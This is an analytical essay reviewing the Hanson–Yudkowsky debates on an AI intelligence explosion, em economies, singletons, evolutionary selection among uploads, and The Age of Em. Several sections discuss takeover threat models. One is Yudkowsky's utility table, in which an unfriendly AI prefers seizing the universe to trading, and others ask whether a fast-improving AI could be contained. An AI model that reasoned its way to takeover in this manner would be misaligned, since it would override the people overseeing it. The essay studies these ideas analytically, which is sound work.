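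If efficiency rises only with the square root of knowledge, the larger project still doubles its efficiency in about 73 days, but the next doubling takes 146 days and the one after that 292. Whether the project pulls far ahead of its rivals therefore depends on how quickly the returns to research diminish, and the equation doesn't determine that. Shulman expected the easy improvements to last long enough for the project to pull ahead, since a few thousand human researchers would still have been making good progress when the ems took over.

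Hanson called this "a basic economic confusion". Suppose an em costs its owner $20,000 a year to run, but other firms would pay $100,000 for its work. If the owner uses it for research instead, he gives up that $100,000. A rival would pay the same amount to rent a similar em, so the owner's research isn't really cheaper. Yudkowsky answered that the owner gets its researchers wholesale while everyone else pays retail.

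Hanson's reasoning holds if the owner can rent out as many ems as it likes at the going price. A sole supplier of millions of ems can't, because each extra batch lowers the price of the rest. It may lose very little income by keeping a large number for its own research. Shulman added that the firm could earn money by selling music, games and books online while keeping its software on site. Hanson's argument is much stronger when several suppliers compete.

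Hanson also doubted that the ems would stay united. Profit-seeking firms would scan people who were sane and could earn high wages, and he thought such people were "unlikely to be pathologically loyal". He pointed out that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. He agreed that one could imagine an economically powerful Stalin running such a project, but he expected it would take some time before anyone could change human nature very much.

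Twins are a weak comparison because they have had their whole lives to grow apart, while two copies restored from the same file last Monday differ by only a few days of experience. But a researcher who is restored every Monday also forgets what she learned during the week. The project has to let its ems change if they are to make discoveries, and then judge which changes are safe. The earlier versions who judge these changes may not understand what the later ones have learned.

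Shulman thought it absurd to expect such a firm to stay private. He thought any American or Chinese president who understood the consequences would nationalize it. Hanson replied that countries would adopt ems for the same reason they adopt any cheaper way of doing something, and that ems were nothing like nuclear weapons, which are only good for war. He said that Shulman's comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants" and asked whether any social scientist found them even remotely plausible. The economist James Miller said he did. He imagined ten people on an island with little food, where any one of them might live longest by killing the rest.

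Hanson's charge was wrong about what Shulman wanted. Shulman said that an unstable arms race leaves a choice between treaties backed by inspection and trust in the motives of whoever is ahead, and that he preferred treaties.

His strongest point against Hanson was that anyone who can make ems give up their hardware peacefully could also use the ems for conquest. This shows that the same means would serve both purposes, but not that one group would hold all of them. If a thousand firms can each switch off only their own ems, the ems may be under firm control without anyone controlling the world.

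### "Total Tech Wars"

A week after his first exchange with Shulman, Hanson answered both him and Yudkowsky in "Total Tech Wars". Yudkowsky had imagined a world that already has nanotechnology, where one state gets working em researchers a day before anyone else. Within an hour its ems might run at a hundred thousand times human speed, and within another hour at a million times.

Hanson replied that every new technology helps some people more than others, so anyone can describe it as a war. If enough people believe that the other side will accept only total victory, they stop cooperating, put everything into winning, and give the other side good reason to do the same. He called this a "self-fulfilling prophecy" and said that even careless talk of such a war could help start one. He also thought governments have a poor record in technology races, since they overestimate the advantage of being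 first and often back projects that fail.

But he conceded part of the argument. If one group made the last breakthrough in modelling brain cells when the hardware for an em already cost far less than a human wage, it could gain enormous wealth. If the group believed it was in a total war, it might turn that wealth into overwhelming military power. And people with enough reason to expect this of others might have to act accordingly. He wanted a reason to think that ems or AI would lead to war when most large technologies don't.

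Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "total tech war", which he found inflammatory. He preferred "winner-take-all", by which he meant that a technology tends to give one party the option of becoming a singleton. Whether it takes the option, and what it does afterwards, are separate matters. He then put the choice facing an unfriendly AI that has nanotechnology before anyone else into numbers:

| What the AI does | What it gains |
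|---|---|
| Shares its technology and trades | 10 |
| Takes over the universe | 1,000 |

The figures are in "utilons", or units of utility. On these figures the AI takes over, and it needn't hate anyone to do so.

The table assumes that a takeover is sure to succeed. Even if a failed attempt would leave the AI with nothing, it would still prefer to try whenever its chance of success was above 1%, since 1% of 1,000 is 10. The prize is so much larger than the gains from trade that the world would be safe only if the chance of success were tiny. Yudkowsky's argument is hard to rebut once an AI has this choice, but Hanson doubted that any AI would have it.

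Yudkowsky described three ways a technology might develop. Progress might be smooth enough that nobody can dominate, even if nobody shares. It might be steeper, so that one party pulls ahead if everyone keeps secrets but not if everyone trades discoveries. Or it might contain cliffs, so that one more discovery lets a party take over the world no matter how much everyone has shared before. He put AI in the third case and thought nanotechnology was probably in the second. He accepted Hanson's warning about self-fulfilling prophecies only for the second case, because only there does the outcome depend on whether people trust one another.

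### The conditions on which each would change his plans

The next day, in "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky asked Hanson for a "line of retreat", a plan for what to do if Hanson turned out to be wrong. Hanson answered that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight for himself or for those who most shared his values. Yudkowsky thought Hanson was giving up too soon, and that someone who came to believe in sudden jumps should start by looking for ways to avoid the war.

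As a fallback, Yudkowsky said that if minds turned out not to improve themselves quickly enough to take over, he would want uploads to set up something like a constitutional operating system. Majority vote would control the root account, which can override everything else on the computer. This would keep the uploads' descendants from wasting the universe in a race to seize it.

So a slow takeoff wouldn't have persuaded him of Hanson's view of the future. He called a future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent", because too many agents would spend their resources on attack and defence. He also pointed out that any world that has abolished slavery must be able to stop people from doing certain things with their computers. Otherwise a sadist could run and torture a vast number of captive minds in a remote star system. He allowed that this might not require a singleton in the strict sense,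 but thought it would at least require certain stable rules that hold everywhere.

Hanson granted that we might want a singleton if we could choose the right sort, but he worried about the war it might take to create one. He said that telling the world you are building an AI and expect it to take over sounds like "a declaration of total war on the rest of the world". Yudkowsky answered that he cooperated with the world whenever he shopped at a supermarket and that the project had yet to stab anyone in the throat. Hanson compared the situation to a person stepping on an ant. The ant may well see it as total war, even if the person is barely trying. If the person has badly underestimated the ant, announcing the plan could get him hurt.

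Hanson's comparison separates two risks. The danger comes from the AI if foom is possible. Even if it isn't, people who say they are planning one may frighten governments or rivals into a harmful conflict. Yudkowsky's good intentions are a defense against the charge of aggression, but they do little to reduce this second risk because outsiders can't easily check them.

On the same day, in "Stuck In Throat", Hanson restated Yudkowsky's position that a human-level AI could go from much stupider than humans to much smarter in less than a week, and that nobody could then contain it. On this view, if we also couldn't stop everyone else from trying to build one, the only reasonable strategy would be to try to be first with a Friendly AI. Hanson said he didn't disagree with this conclusion, but he had trouble with the claims leading up to it. He objected above all to the speed, which he thought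 was far out of line with earlier growth and with the time rivals would need to react. In a comment he added that, given those assumptions, he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition.

In his list of positions of 11 December, Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold even if the foom took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky said that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but has happened before. Outsiders could do little within a week even if they knew about the project and acted together, but whether two years is fast enough depends on whether the project stays secret and, if it doesn't, whether the people who find out can act together.

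### "Your love"

Yudkowsky's plan for avoiding a conflict over values was coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which an AI would follow what humanity would want on reflection. If competent and well-meaning AI projects all agreed to this, they would have less reason to race than if one built a libertarian AI and another a socialist one. He therefore thought it unfair of Hanson to describe Friendly AI as a war on everyone else.

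Hanson objected that even an indirect choice of values is somebody's choice. He compared values to love. A man might love Suzy, or kind and pretty women in general, or whichever woman a panel of judges picks for him, and even that last, very indirect love is still his. An AI that follows the wishes produced by a procedure likewise follows "your love", because its maker chose the procedure. Hanson allowed that this might be a superior love, but many people wouldn't be grateful to live under it and would see the attempt as an act of war.

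Yudkowsky replied that someone who volunteers to cut a pie into three equal shares shows that he values fairness, but isn't morally equivalent to someone who takes the whole pie. He added that, by Hanson's reasoning, one might as well call George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy.

This is a good defence against the charge of selfishness, but it doesn't answer the complaint about consent. The other two people at the table may have wanted to divide the pie according to hunger, or may not have agreed that he should cut it. CEV raises the same problem on a larger scale, since somebody has to decide whose wishes count and what kind of reflection may change them. But if Yudkowsky was right about foom, the problem exists without CEV too, because whoever builds the first powerful AI decides these things for everyone, and most builders would do so with less care.

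### The ring of power

In "Not Taking Over the World", posted on 15 December, Yudkowsky asked Hanson what he would do if someone gave him unlimited power. He meant the question to rule out the usual excuses. With unlimited power, Hanson couldn't say that he had to monitor his enemies to prevent a revolt, or that he wanted to help but couldn't. He also couldn't say that an AI has interests of its own and will naturally become a trading partner, since he could build one that isn't conscious and has no interests. He could do nothing, but then he would be leaving people sick when he could cure them. Yudkowsky thought doing nothing would still be right for someone who didn't trust himself not to destroy the world.

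Hanson replied by describing a ring of power on a pedestal, with a dozen people standing around it. Whoever takes it first becomes invincible. Hanson said he would take the ring if he thought that no deal was possible, that someone else was about to grab it, and that he would use it better than that person. He accepted that the others might regard this as an act of war and kill him before he reached it. Once he had the ring, he would think very carefully, choose advisers, and listen to them.

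Yudkowsky pointed out that he had asked what Hanson would do if he already had the ring. Hanson still wouldn't name a goal. He said he would advise any ring-bearer to make no sudden moves, and that he couldn't know what he would conclude without thinking it through carefully. He thought that would take too much effort now for such an unlikely problem.

That is a fair reason for not writing a plan for the universe in a blog comment. But it holds only if whoever gains the power has time to think afterward. In the default case of foom, the AI fixes its values as it becomes powerful, so a programmer who waits until then to think about them is too late. Hanson and Yudkowsky were closer on what to do with absolute power than on almost anything else in the debate. Yudkowsky's CEV can be seen as one way to build Hanson's advice into the AI, because it tells the AI to find out what people would want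 after thinking carefully.

Hanson said he hadn't meant to express dissatisfaction with Yudkowsky's plans for the ring. He thought someone should work on such plans even if the chance of needing them was rather small, and he approved of Yudkowsky doing so. But he objected that if enough people overestimated that chance, they would neglect other important scenarios. He felt the same way about global warming, which he considered a real problem that took too much attention away from other problems.

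### The debate at Jane Street

In June 2011, at Jane Street Capital, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon control a larger share of the world than the first farmers and industrialists did. Hanson disputed only how likely Yudkowsky was to be right. He said at the start that there was a chance, that somebody should be working on it, and that he was glad it was Yudkowsky.

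Much of the evening concerned what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky guessed that about ten large insights were still missing, certainly more than one and probably fewer than a hundred. Hanson thought that minds are powerful mainly because they contain many useful things. He compared a mind to New York, whose greatness doesn't come from any single feature, and argued that a better-planned city in the desert would attract few people. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine designed to do one job. If he was right, one team could find the missing insights and build a powerful mind, but on Hanson's view no team could collect enough small improvements alone.

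Hanson and Yudkowsky each conceded something. Hanson volunteered a scenario much closer to what Yudkowsky feared. An em doesn't work at all until the modelling is right, and then it works as well as a person. If computers were already cheap by then, the first team to get the modelling right could make a great many fast ems at once. Hanson thought this relatively unlikely, because he expected computing to be the last part to become affordable. Yudkowsky gave up a claim, which he attributed to Shulman, that a company whose ems ran 10% faster would soon control the whole market. He conceded that this wouldn't happen in real life, though only because real markets are inefficient. He cited a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, yet the worst still took ten years to go out of business.

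They also agreed that a faster rise is more likely to be local if the speed of everything else stays the same. Suppose rivals learn everything the leading team does, but six months late. A leader working at normal speed is then six months ahead, while one working a hundred times faster is ahead by fifty years of ordinary progress. Leaks that keep competitors level in an ordinary industry may therefore do little to restrain a very fast leader. But if the rivals speed up as well, they can cover the same ground in far less time, so Hanson kept asking whether the whole world would be speeding up or only one laboratory.

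Before the debate, 45 people in the audience sided with Yudkowsky and 40 with Hanson. Afterwards, 32 sided with Yudkowsky and 33 with Hanson. Hanson technically won, but mostly because people on both sides had become undecided. In a post a few days later, he noted that contrarians usually win such debates and that people could probably learn little about him from the result.

The same post, "Debating Yudkowsky", says that a local foom would require many undiscovered insights into how to think in general, each too deep for ordinary humans to use. An AI built on one such insight would also have to find the next faster than all the other teams combined. Hanson ruled out two advantages that Yudkowsky often mentioned, fast chips and code that can change itself, because every competing team would have them. He also argued that most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to use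 old methods on a larger scale.

In 2013 Hanson replied to a complaint that he treated the farming and industrial revolutions as the one true analogy for AI, calling them only a "useful, if weak" guide. He agreed that an AI able to redesign its own mind would be something new. But he argued that dozens of new factors had appeared over the last few million years, while overall growth had suddenly and lastingly sped up only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Each time, he said, the gains had been spread more equally. Three cases are weak evidence for a trend, however, and in the first the leader displaced everybody else.

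Hanson and Yudkowsky hardly discussed values in their Jane Street debate until the end, when Yudkowsky said that even a widely shared takeoff would leave one group behind, the people whose biological brains nobody could upgrade. By then neither man disputed that machines would eventually hold most of the power.

### What deep learning changed

Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on large amounts of data, transformed AI in the decade after Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson. In a 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky said that it had scaled and generalized "much faster and earlier" than the picture he had argued for. He took this as a warning that reality can be more extreme than the views he felt sure of.

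It also suggests that Yudkowsky had put too much weight on deep insights. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thought that someone with Yudkowsky's models should be surprised by how much computing power had mattered. That makes Hanson's remark about cheap hardware and old methods look more plausible. But Hanson was also partly wrong about how to build a capable AI. His favourite example of a promising AI project, Douglas Lenat's Cyc, was an attempt to write knowledge in by hand, whereas much of what the networks can do comes from general training on data.

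The importance of computing power makes the scenario of a small team in a basement less likely, because huge data centres are expensive and hard to hide, but it doesn't make concentrated power less likely. If only a few companies or governments can afford the hardware, the danger looks more like Shulman's national project, in which an organization with recognizable human aims controls a large share of the world's computers.

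Another participant in the later discussions with Yudkowsky pointed out that AI had passed human ability in one field after another over decades, and had mastered a good deal of mathematics and language with far less computing power than a brain. He took this as evidence that the rise of AI would be smoother than the rise of humans, though he still expected progress to accelerate wildly once AI fed back into AI research. Yudkowsky could accept that progress had been smooth so far, because he distinguished between systems improving as people give them more hardware and training, which may go on for years, and a system becoming able to carry on improving itself, which may happen at some point. He thought this point wasn't far above human ability and might be below it. He thought someone like the mathematician John von Neumann could probably reach it if he could think at high speed, read his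 own source code and try out changes on copies of himself.

We therefore can't confirm or refute foom from the speed or smoothness of the rise. Evidence about the feedback itself would be more useful. An AI might write nearly all of a company's code and still speed up the company's research only modestly. If coding used to take half of the researchers' time and now takes none, the work goes twice as fast, and its pace then depends on experiments, computing power and human decisions. A runaway would also require each improvement to make the next one easier to reach, as in the version of Shulman's model where efficiency keeps pace with knowledge. A local runaway would require, in addition, that the leader's advantage over its closest rivals grow. If several laboratories sped up together, Yudkowsky could be right about the feedback while Hanson was right about who would benefit from it.

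## What would competition among ems select for?

If no singleton decides what ems want, their values will depend on which ems multiply. Long before the foom debate, Hanson (1997) wrote in *Evolved Preferences*, a mailing-list post, that a rich civilization run by people like us might be a glorious place, since we would probably approve of its choices about science, freedom and nature. But he asked whether our descendants would want what we want, or whether evolutionary pressure would change the mix of preferences. In another post, Hanson (2003) argued that nobody can take over evolution in the long run without unified control of the universe. Without such control, he expected the preferences that produce the most descendants to win.

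Hanson returned to the question in *Evolved Desires*, posted on 5 December 2008. Choosing between a singleton and a competitive world requires knowing what the competitive world would be like. He thought that studying selection could help with the hardest part of that forecast, "what creatures want", and that economists already had suitable mathematics.

### Patience and risk

Hanson first argued that selection would make ems more patient than humans. A human parent shares only half its genes with a child. A generation later the parent is too old to reproduce, so only half-relations can use what it saved, and those savings count half as much towards spreading its genes. Selection therefore favours parents who discount the future by half per generation. Such a parent would take 100 units of food now over 150 a generation later, because the later 150 count as only 75. An em's copy is a full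 relation, so the em should wait for the 150, unless the population is growing so fast that early resources are worth much more. Hanson expected this patience to give creatures that copy themselves a substantial advantage.

Hanson had summarized some of the research in a 1997 message that Lorrey (1997) quoted in his reply. Hanson said that halving per generation fits historical interest rates. With 25-year generations, that is about 2.8% a year. He also described a paper by the economists Blume and Easley, who found that asexual reproduction selects for investors with the greatest patience and the most accurate beliefs.

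Risk is more complicated, because selection acts on an em's whole lineage, meaning the em and all its copies. Suppose that in each period a lineage can either grow 1.5-fold for certain or take a bet that is equally likely to triple it or halve it. If a thousand copies each make a separate bet, about half triple and half halve, which leaves about 1,750 copies. The sure gain leaves 1,500. Selection therefore favours copies who take such risks separately.

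Now suppose that all thousand copies share one bet, perhaps because they have all trained for the same untested trade. They become either 3,000 or 500. One win and one loss multiply the lineage by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 over two periods, or about 1.22 per period, while the sure gain would have multiplied it by 2.25. The difference grows over ten periods:

| | Sure gain | Shared bet |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth per period | 1.5-fold | 1.75-fold |
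| Typical growth per period | 1.5-fold | about 1.22-fold |
| Average size after ten periods | about 58 times the start | about 269 times the start |
| Typical size after ten periods | about 58 times the start | about 7.6 times the start |
| Chance of being the larger lineage | about 83% | about 17% |

A few very lucky lineages account for the high average. A lineage that wins all ten bets, which happens once in 1,024 tries, grows more than 59,000-fold. After a hundred periods, the betting lineage has about a 1% chance of being ahead, so the population would almost certainly consist mostly of ems who take the sure gain.

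Hanson therefore expected evolved creatures to be terrified of global catastrophe, mildly worried about car accidents and completely indifferent to contests within their own lineage. In 1997 he had suggested that the same distinction might explain why people worry less about heart attacks than about war or plague. The distinction is also a reason to expect that ems would hardly mind ending if other copies of them survived.

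### The logarithm

Hanson claimed that when risks are shared, selection favours creatures with logarithmic preferences. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so they are a natural way to score growth. In the example, the sure gain scores ln 1.5, or about 0.41 per period. The bet scores the average of ln 3 and ln 0.5, or about 0.20, so a creature that maximizes the expected logarithm takes the sure gain.

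He put the general claim as a formula:

*U(r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ) = u(r₁) + u(r₂) + … + u(rₙ)*

Each *r* is the lineage's growth ratio in one period, so the product of all the *r*s is its growth over the whole history. *U* describes what the creature wants at the end, and *u* describes how it should value growth in a single period. If the choices and chances in one period don't affect those in another, the creature can maximize *U* by picking the option with the highest expected *u* each time. Hanson argued that for most versions of *U*, *u* is close to the logarithm when there are many periods. A creature that is not very averse to risk in the final outcome could therefore still be cautious in every period.

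The formula is exact only if *U* is itself logarithmic, and its accuracy as an approximation depends on what the creature wants at the end. Suppose an em wants the largest expected number of descendants. If the periods are independent, ten bets give an expected growth of 1.75¹⁰, so she should bet every time, however many periods there are. Another em wants the largest expected share of the population, and her only rival is an equally large lineage that always takes the sure gain. A 59,000-fold win is of little extra use to her, since her share can't exceed 100%. If she bets ten times, her expected share is about 27%, and it falls towards zero as the number of periods grows.

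Hanson's example was a creature that cares about what fraction of the reachable universe its lineage will hold in a trillion years, and this creature resembles the second em. But he said in the comments that linear preferences over final outcomes lead to logarithmic choices at each step, which is wrong for the first em.

### A war for the solar system

Hanson was answering Shulman, who had argued that evolved creatures might fight a terrible war over the solar system before anyone could send colonists out of it. The winner would go on to own nearly everything within reach. Shulman reasoned that if a lineage values its share of the final total, a 1% chance of winning everything is as good as a peaceful division among a hundred equal lineages, so a 2% chance would be worth a war. A lineage with logarithmic preferences would instead refuse any war that might wipe it out, even with a 99% chance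 of winning, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

In the argument that followed, reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky's e-book, Shulman accepted that a lineage that keeps taking a fixed risk of extinction will die out if the gambles never end. But he was discussing a finite series of gambles with a finite prize, and he thought that creatures indifferent to risk over the whole history would tend to win the prize.

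Hanson replied that the war would be only one of many occasions in the next trillion years when a lineage might die out, so evolved creatures had no reason to treat it differently. Even if they knew it was the last, selection couldn't have prepared them for it, because nobody had ever been through a last contest. Shulman answered that a creature able to plan ahead doesn't need this preparation. If it directly wants the most descendants, it will copy whatever behaviour works best while contests repeat, then switch as soon as the situation changes.

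This is a good answer if such creatures exist, and ems could certainly plan ahead. But humans can plan ahead too, and few want as many descendants as possible. We evolved desires for sex, status and the company of children, and we use our foresight to pursue those. An em starts with the same desires, so selection would have to change them a great deal before it produced Shulman's warlike planner.

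Yudkowsky first objected that a creature can't have logarithmic preferences over both the whole future and each step. Hanson told him he was mistaken, and Yudkowsky agreed after working it through in the thread. He later accepted that a creature will choose as if it valued the logarithm of its numbers when it faces many future options that all multiply those numbers. He still didn't accept that evolution would make creatures want the logarithm for its own sake. If creatures that want large numbers and creatures that want large logarithms behave the same way, neither has an advantage, because "evolution requires visible differences of behavior on which to operate."

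He also doubted that every option would multiply a lineage's numbers. A small lineage might give "an intergalactic Warren Buffett" 10% of its resources now in exchange for a contract to spend the same amount on recreating its members in a billion years. In a world with many such contracts, creatures that want numbers might end up with most of them.

Hanson agreed that someone could analyse such a world, but said that nobody had done so and that the world so far had been "pretty multiplicative". He then reduced his case against the war to three claims:

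- It isn't obvious that evolution would create creatures who care about a final outcome.
- It isn't obvious that such creatures would be indifferent to risk about that outcome.
- Even if they were, they would have to be rather confident that a war was the last one before they gambled on it.

Yudkowsky said he didn't know about the first claim, though he expected AIs that modify themselves to become maximizers of expected utility by default. Hanson ended with some frustration that people kept treating it as proven that evolution selects for creatures who maximize their expected number of descendants, which he said was false. The shared bet supports him, since it gives a higher expected number of descendants but nearly always loses. The result is real, but it covers only attitudes to time and risk, and an em could hold those attitudes whether or not she cared about her friends.

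### The edge of an expanding wave

In "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky cited two of Hanson's papers on space colonization as descriptions of life without a singleton. He feared that most agents would degenerate into "rapacious hardscrapple frontier replicators" and that a universe that could have held happy people would go to waste. He didn't suggest that Hanson approved of this, but he was puzzled that someone who had written these papers still disliked singletons so much.

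Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, wanted to give astronomers who search for alien civilizations something better than their intuitions about how aliens behave. In his model, colonists send seeds to "oases" such as stars. A seed that survives the journey builds up local industry and then launches seeds of its own. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis, and nobody enforces property rights in the empty ones. The expected number of seeds that a colony delivers to the next region is

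*G = N / A*

where *N* is the number of seeds it launches and *A* is the number it must launch for one to survive the trip.

Suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in 500 survives, so *G* is 2. Its descendants double in number every generation, so they can launch sooner or fly faster and still replace themselves, even though they lose more seeds. Those who do so pull ahead, leaving the more cautious colonists behind the front. This continues until only one seed in 1,000 survives and *G* has fallen to 1. The front then moves at the highest speed that colonists can sustain without dying out.

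Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fell behind but kept their ancestors' preferences would rush to catch up rather than build lasting civilizations. They could wait indefinitely for an investment to pay off if it kept pace with the colonization wave, yet care nothing for a star system they were about to leave.

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) retold this for a popular book about life in a million years. He gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants. Colonists near the front would spend little on luxuries and have lives about as hard as those of wild animals or most people in history. But he thought they could "still find value, nobility, and happiness", because to them a hard life would be normal.

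The chapter is more cheerful about the regions behind the front. A lineage can stay competitive for a long time even if it sometimes leaves behind a few colonists who give up the race. Conquering a settled oasis takes far more resources than it yields, so these few could keep their homes and slowly fill the empty oases nearby. Selection would do little to determine what they were like, and Hanson called their strategies "somewhat arbitrary". He expected them to turn dead and empty regions into lively ones.

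This matters for Yudkowsky's use of the papers because nearly all of the settled volume lies behind the front. If the front has travelled 1,000 light-years and the race is intense only in the outermost ten, the race affects about 3% of the volume. So the model doesn't imply that the vast majority of agents would live like frontier colonists. But arbitrary values may still be bad if Yudkowsky was right about the fragility of value.

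The harsh result also requires many generations. Suppose one lineage spends 1% of its resources in every generation on music, which does nothing for its growth, while a rival spends nothing on it. The musical lineage is still about 90% as large as its rival after ten generations, but less than 1% as large after 500. *Space races*, a later paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists make many short hops, while colonists who travel very long distances would go through few generations, so competition might lead them to different strategies. Hanson had assumed that colonists could not reliably travel a million light-years.

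He had also assumed that nobody coordinates the colonists. While growth near Earth remains fast, later, richer expeditions can overrun anyone who breaks the rules. Once that growth slows, colonists who leave fast enough are out of reach, because neither weapons nor messages can travel faster than light. So any attempt to control what colonists become would have to succeed before enough of them have left.

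### What ems might trade away

In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom imagined uploads who buy some of their thinking from specialists. An upload that seldom does arithmetic might delete its own ability and hire a better module when it needs one. If the same is true of memory, planning and judgement, a business might eventually do best by connecting such modules directly, without any complete person. The economy could go on producing marvels although nobody would be conscious of them. In a milder version, people survive but stop joking, dancing and making music. Bostrom thought that these activities may have evolved partly to show off one's qualities, and that they could disappear if employers and partners found easier ways to check those qualities.

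Both stories depend on facts that nobody had in 2004. Perhaps a mind has to be conscious to work well, or perhaps humour helps a team solve problems. If so, competition would preserve consciousness or humour, but only while it remained useful, and ems that their makers could edit would have many more ways to replace it than any animal has had.

Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, extended the worry to competition in general. He used Moloch, an ancient god to whom people sacrificed children, as a name for what he called multipolar traps. In these traps, rivals compete for one thing, and one of them finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else they all value. The others must then make the same sacrifice "or be outcompeted and replaced", as one reader wrote in notes on the essay.

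As an invented example, suppose a hundred firms each give their em workers two hours off in every twenty. One firm cancels the break, gets about 11% more work from the same hardware and lowers its prices. The other firms have to follow or close. If they all follow, each firm ends up with the same market share as before, and no em has any time off. All hundred owners may have preferred the old arrangement and may still prefer it. Customers do gain from the lower prices, a benefit that Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's examples tend to leave out.

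Alexander gave four reasons why competition hasn't already made the world much worse. Spare resources let people behave uncompetitively for a while, as in Hanson's "dream time". Physical needs limit what can be sacrificed, since a slave who never eats can't work. Firms often win by giving customers what they want, and people can agree on rules and enforce them. But technology could weaken the first three restraints. For instance, an em needs no food, and its owner can replace it with a rested copy. Alexander hoped for what he called a Gardener, a power above the competition that would optimize the world for human values. This is close to Yudkowsky's Friendly AI.

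*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, argues that Alexander was too pessimistic because he seemed to assume that people are completely selfish. It suggests that niceness could win if people were only 95% selfish. A little goodwill can hold an agreement together, because people will shun a cheat even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. Whether goodwill lasts among ems depends on how it affects those who have it. Selection will favour trustworthiness if employers and partners prefer to deal with trustworthy ems. But if generosity only leaves ems with less to spend on making copies, generous ems will end up like the lineage that spent 1% on music.

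### From a forecast to a verdict

Selection theory predicts that behaviour that speeds up growth will become common if lineages differ in how they behave, copies behave like their originals, and competition goes unrestrained for many generations. The theory doesn't specify which behaviour this is. That depends on empirical questions, such as whether tired workers make expensive mistakes or whether ems with friends earn more than ems without them, and in 2008 there were no ems to study.

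Yudkowsky's point about visible behaviour limits the forecast further. One em may work all day because she loves the work, and another because she loves her sister and is saving to help her. If they do the same work and make the same number of copies, neither has a selective advantage. Competition therefore puts much more pressure on how ems spend their time and money than on what they care about. But a love of music survives only in a poor sense if it never leads anyone to play or listen. Once a value stops affecting behaviour, an accident in copying or training can also remove it without making the lineage less competitive.

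Whether such a future would be bad depends on what we think is good. Few people would dispute that Bostrom's economy without consciousness would be bad. The frontier colonists' future is more open to dispute, because they are conscious, have aims of their own and may be happy. Readers who think a good life needs leisure will pity them, but those who care mainly about whether people are glad to be alive may not. Yudkowsky compared the frontier with a universe of "happy, safe agents having complex fun", and by that standard it is an enormous waste. Hanson wrote that he was neither praising the frontier nor warning against it. He could imagine better worlds and worse ones, and said that whether this one attracted or repelled him "must depend on the other realistic options on the table."

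## The Age of Em and the worth of an em's life

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), published in June 2016, gave Hanson's critics a detailed description of a competitive em world to judge. Hanson assumed that ems will be the first machines able to replace human workers wholesale, that they will arrive within about a century, and that markets will be competitive and lightly regulated. He then applied standard results from physics, economics and psychology to a single scenario, including how ems would cool their cities and how they would swear. He thought his analysis would usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions held, and at least 10% once he allowed for the chance that they wouldn't.

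### What Hanson predicted

Hanson pictured billions or even trillions of ems in a few hot, dense cities, most of them copies of the thousand people best suited to em jobs. These people would be about as able and driven as Olympic medallists or heads of state. He expected almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em, once a thousand scanned people were competing for work and engineers had found a thousand useful tweaks to their minds.

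An em's speed depends on how much hardware she rents. Hanson expected speeds from a millionth of the human rate to a million times that rate, with costs in proportion. He expected a typical em to run at a thousand times human speed and so experience a thousand years in one calendar year. The economy might double every month, or grow about 4,000-fold in a year, mainly because factories could make workers as fast as other equipment. He thought the whole era might last only a year or two of calendar time, and he didn't claim to know what would follow.

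Most ems would work for half or more of their waking hours, perhaps twelve hours a day. Much of the work would go to "spurs", copies that an em makes at the start of the working day for one task each. The task often takes about an hour, and the spur then ends or retires to a far slower speed. At any moment most ems would be spurs. Hanson expected them to ask whether they wanted to remember the task rather than whether they should die, an attitude he had already found easy to accept in 2008. They would be much more afraid of the theft of a copy, because the thief could torture it or put it to work.

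Alexander's review on Slate Star Codex gives examples of how copying would change rest and retirement. A hospital lets a surgeon sleep for one night and saves her rested state. Whenever she tires, it lets her finish the operation, deletes her and restarts the saved state, so she never needs a second night. Another employer gives one em a permanent holiday and makes a thousand copies of her every morning to work. All the copies remember a life of leisure, but about 99.9% of the company's ems are at work. In the retirement example, a year at normal speed costs $100 and an em has saved only $10. If she slows down a thousandfold, a year costs her ten cents, which her savings earn at 1% interest. She can then retire indefinitely, though she will experience only about a week every twenty years.

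Off duty, ems would live in beautiful virtual worlds without hunger, dirt or illness. Hanson expected them to care more than we do about honour, order, religion and work, and less about leisure, sharing and variety. He thought farmers had held similar values because they were poor, and that industrial wealth had let people drift back towards the habits of foragers. In *Fuller on Age of Em*, a later reply, he said that most of the changes in values he considered came from changes in income. On this account an em could have the same dispositions as the person she was copied from but live by different values because she is poorer.

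The other changes would come from choosing whom to copy and from editing the copies. Hanson expected brains to remain too complicated for much editing. He thought ems might lose some of their inclination towards art, sex or parenting, but were unlikely to lose any large human capacity completely.

### How Hanson evaluated the em world

In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson wrote that readers would shudder at many of their ancestors' attitudes to slavery, sex and war, and that their descendants would probably differ from them just as much. He thought attitudes change less through moral progress than people suppose, and more through adaptation to new circumstances. He ended his summary of the em era with the claim that "to most ems, it seems good to be an em."

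A chapter near the end reviews several ways to judge such a world. People usually judge distant futures by how warm and moral the inhabitants are, and Hanson thought ems would do well by that standard. He thought they would also do well by a utilitarian standard that counts how many creatures find their lives worth living, partly because productive people tend to be happier. He allowed that a reader who rejected the em future might be staying true to her core values, but he asked her to see it from the ems' point of view first, as a parent should before disowning a child.

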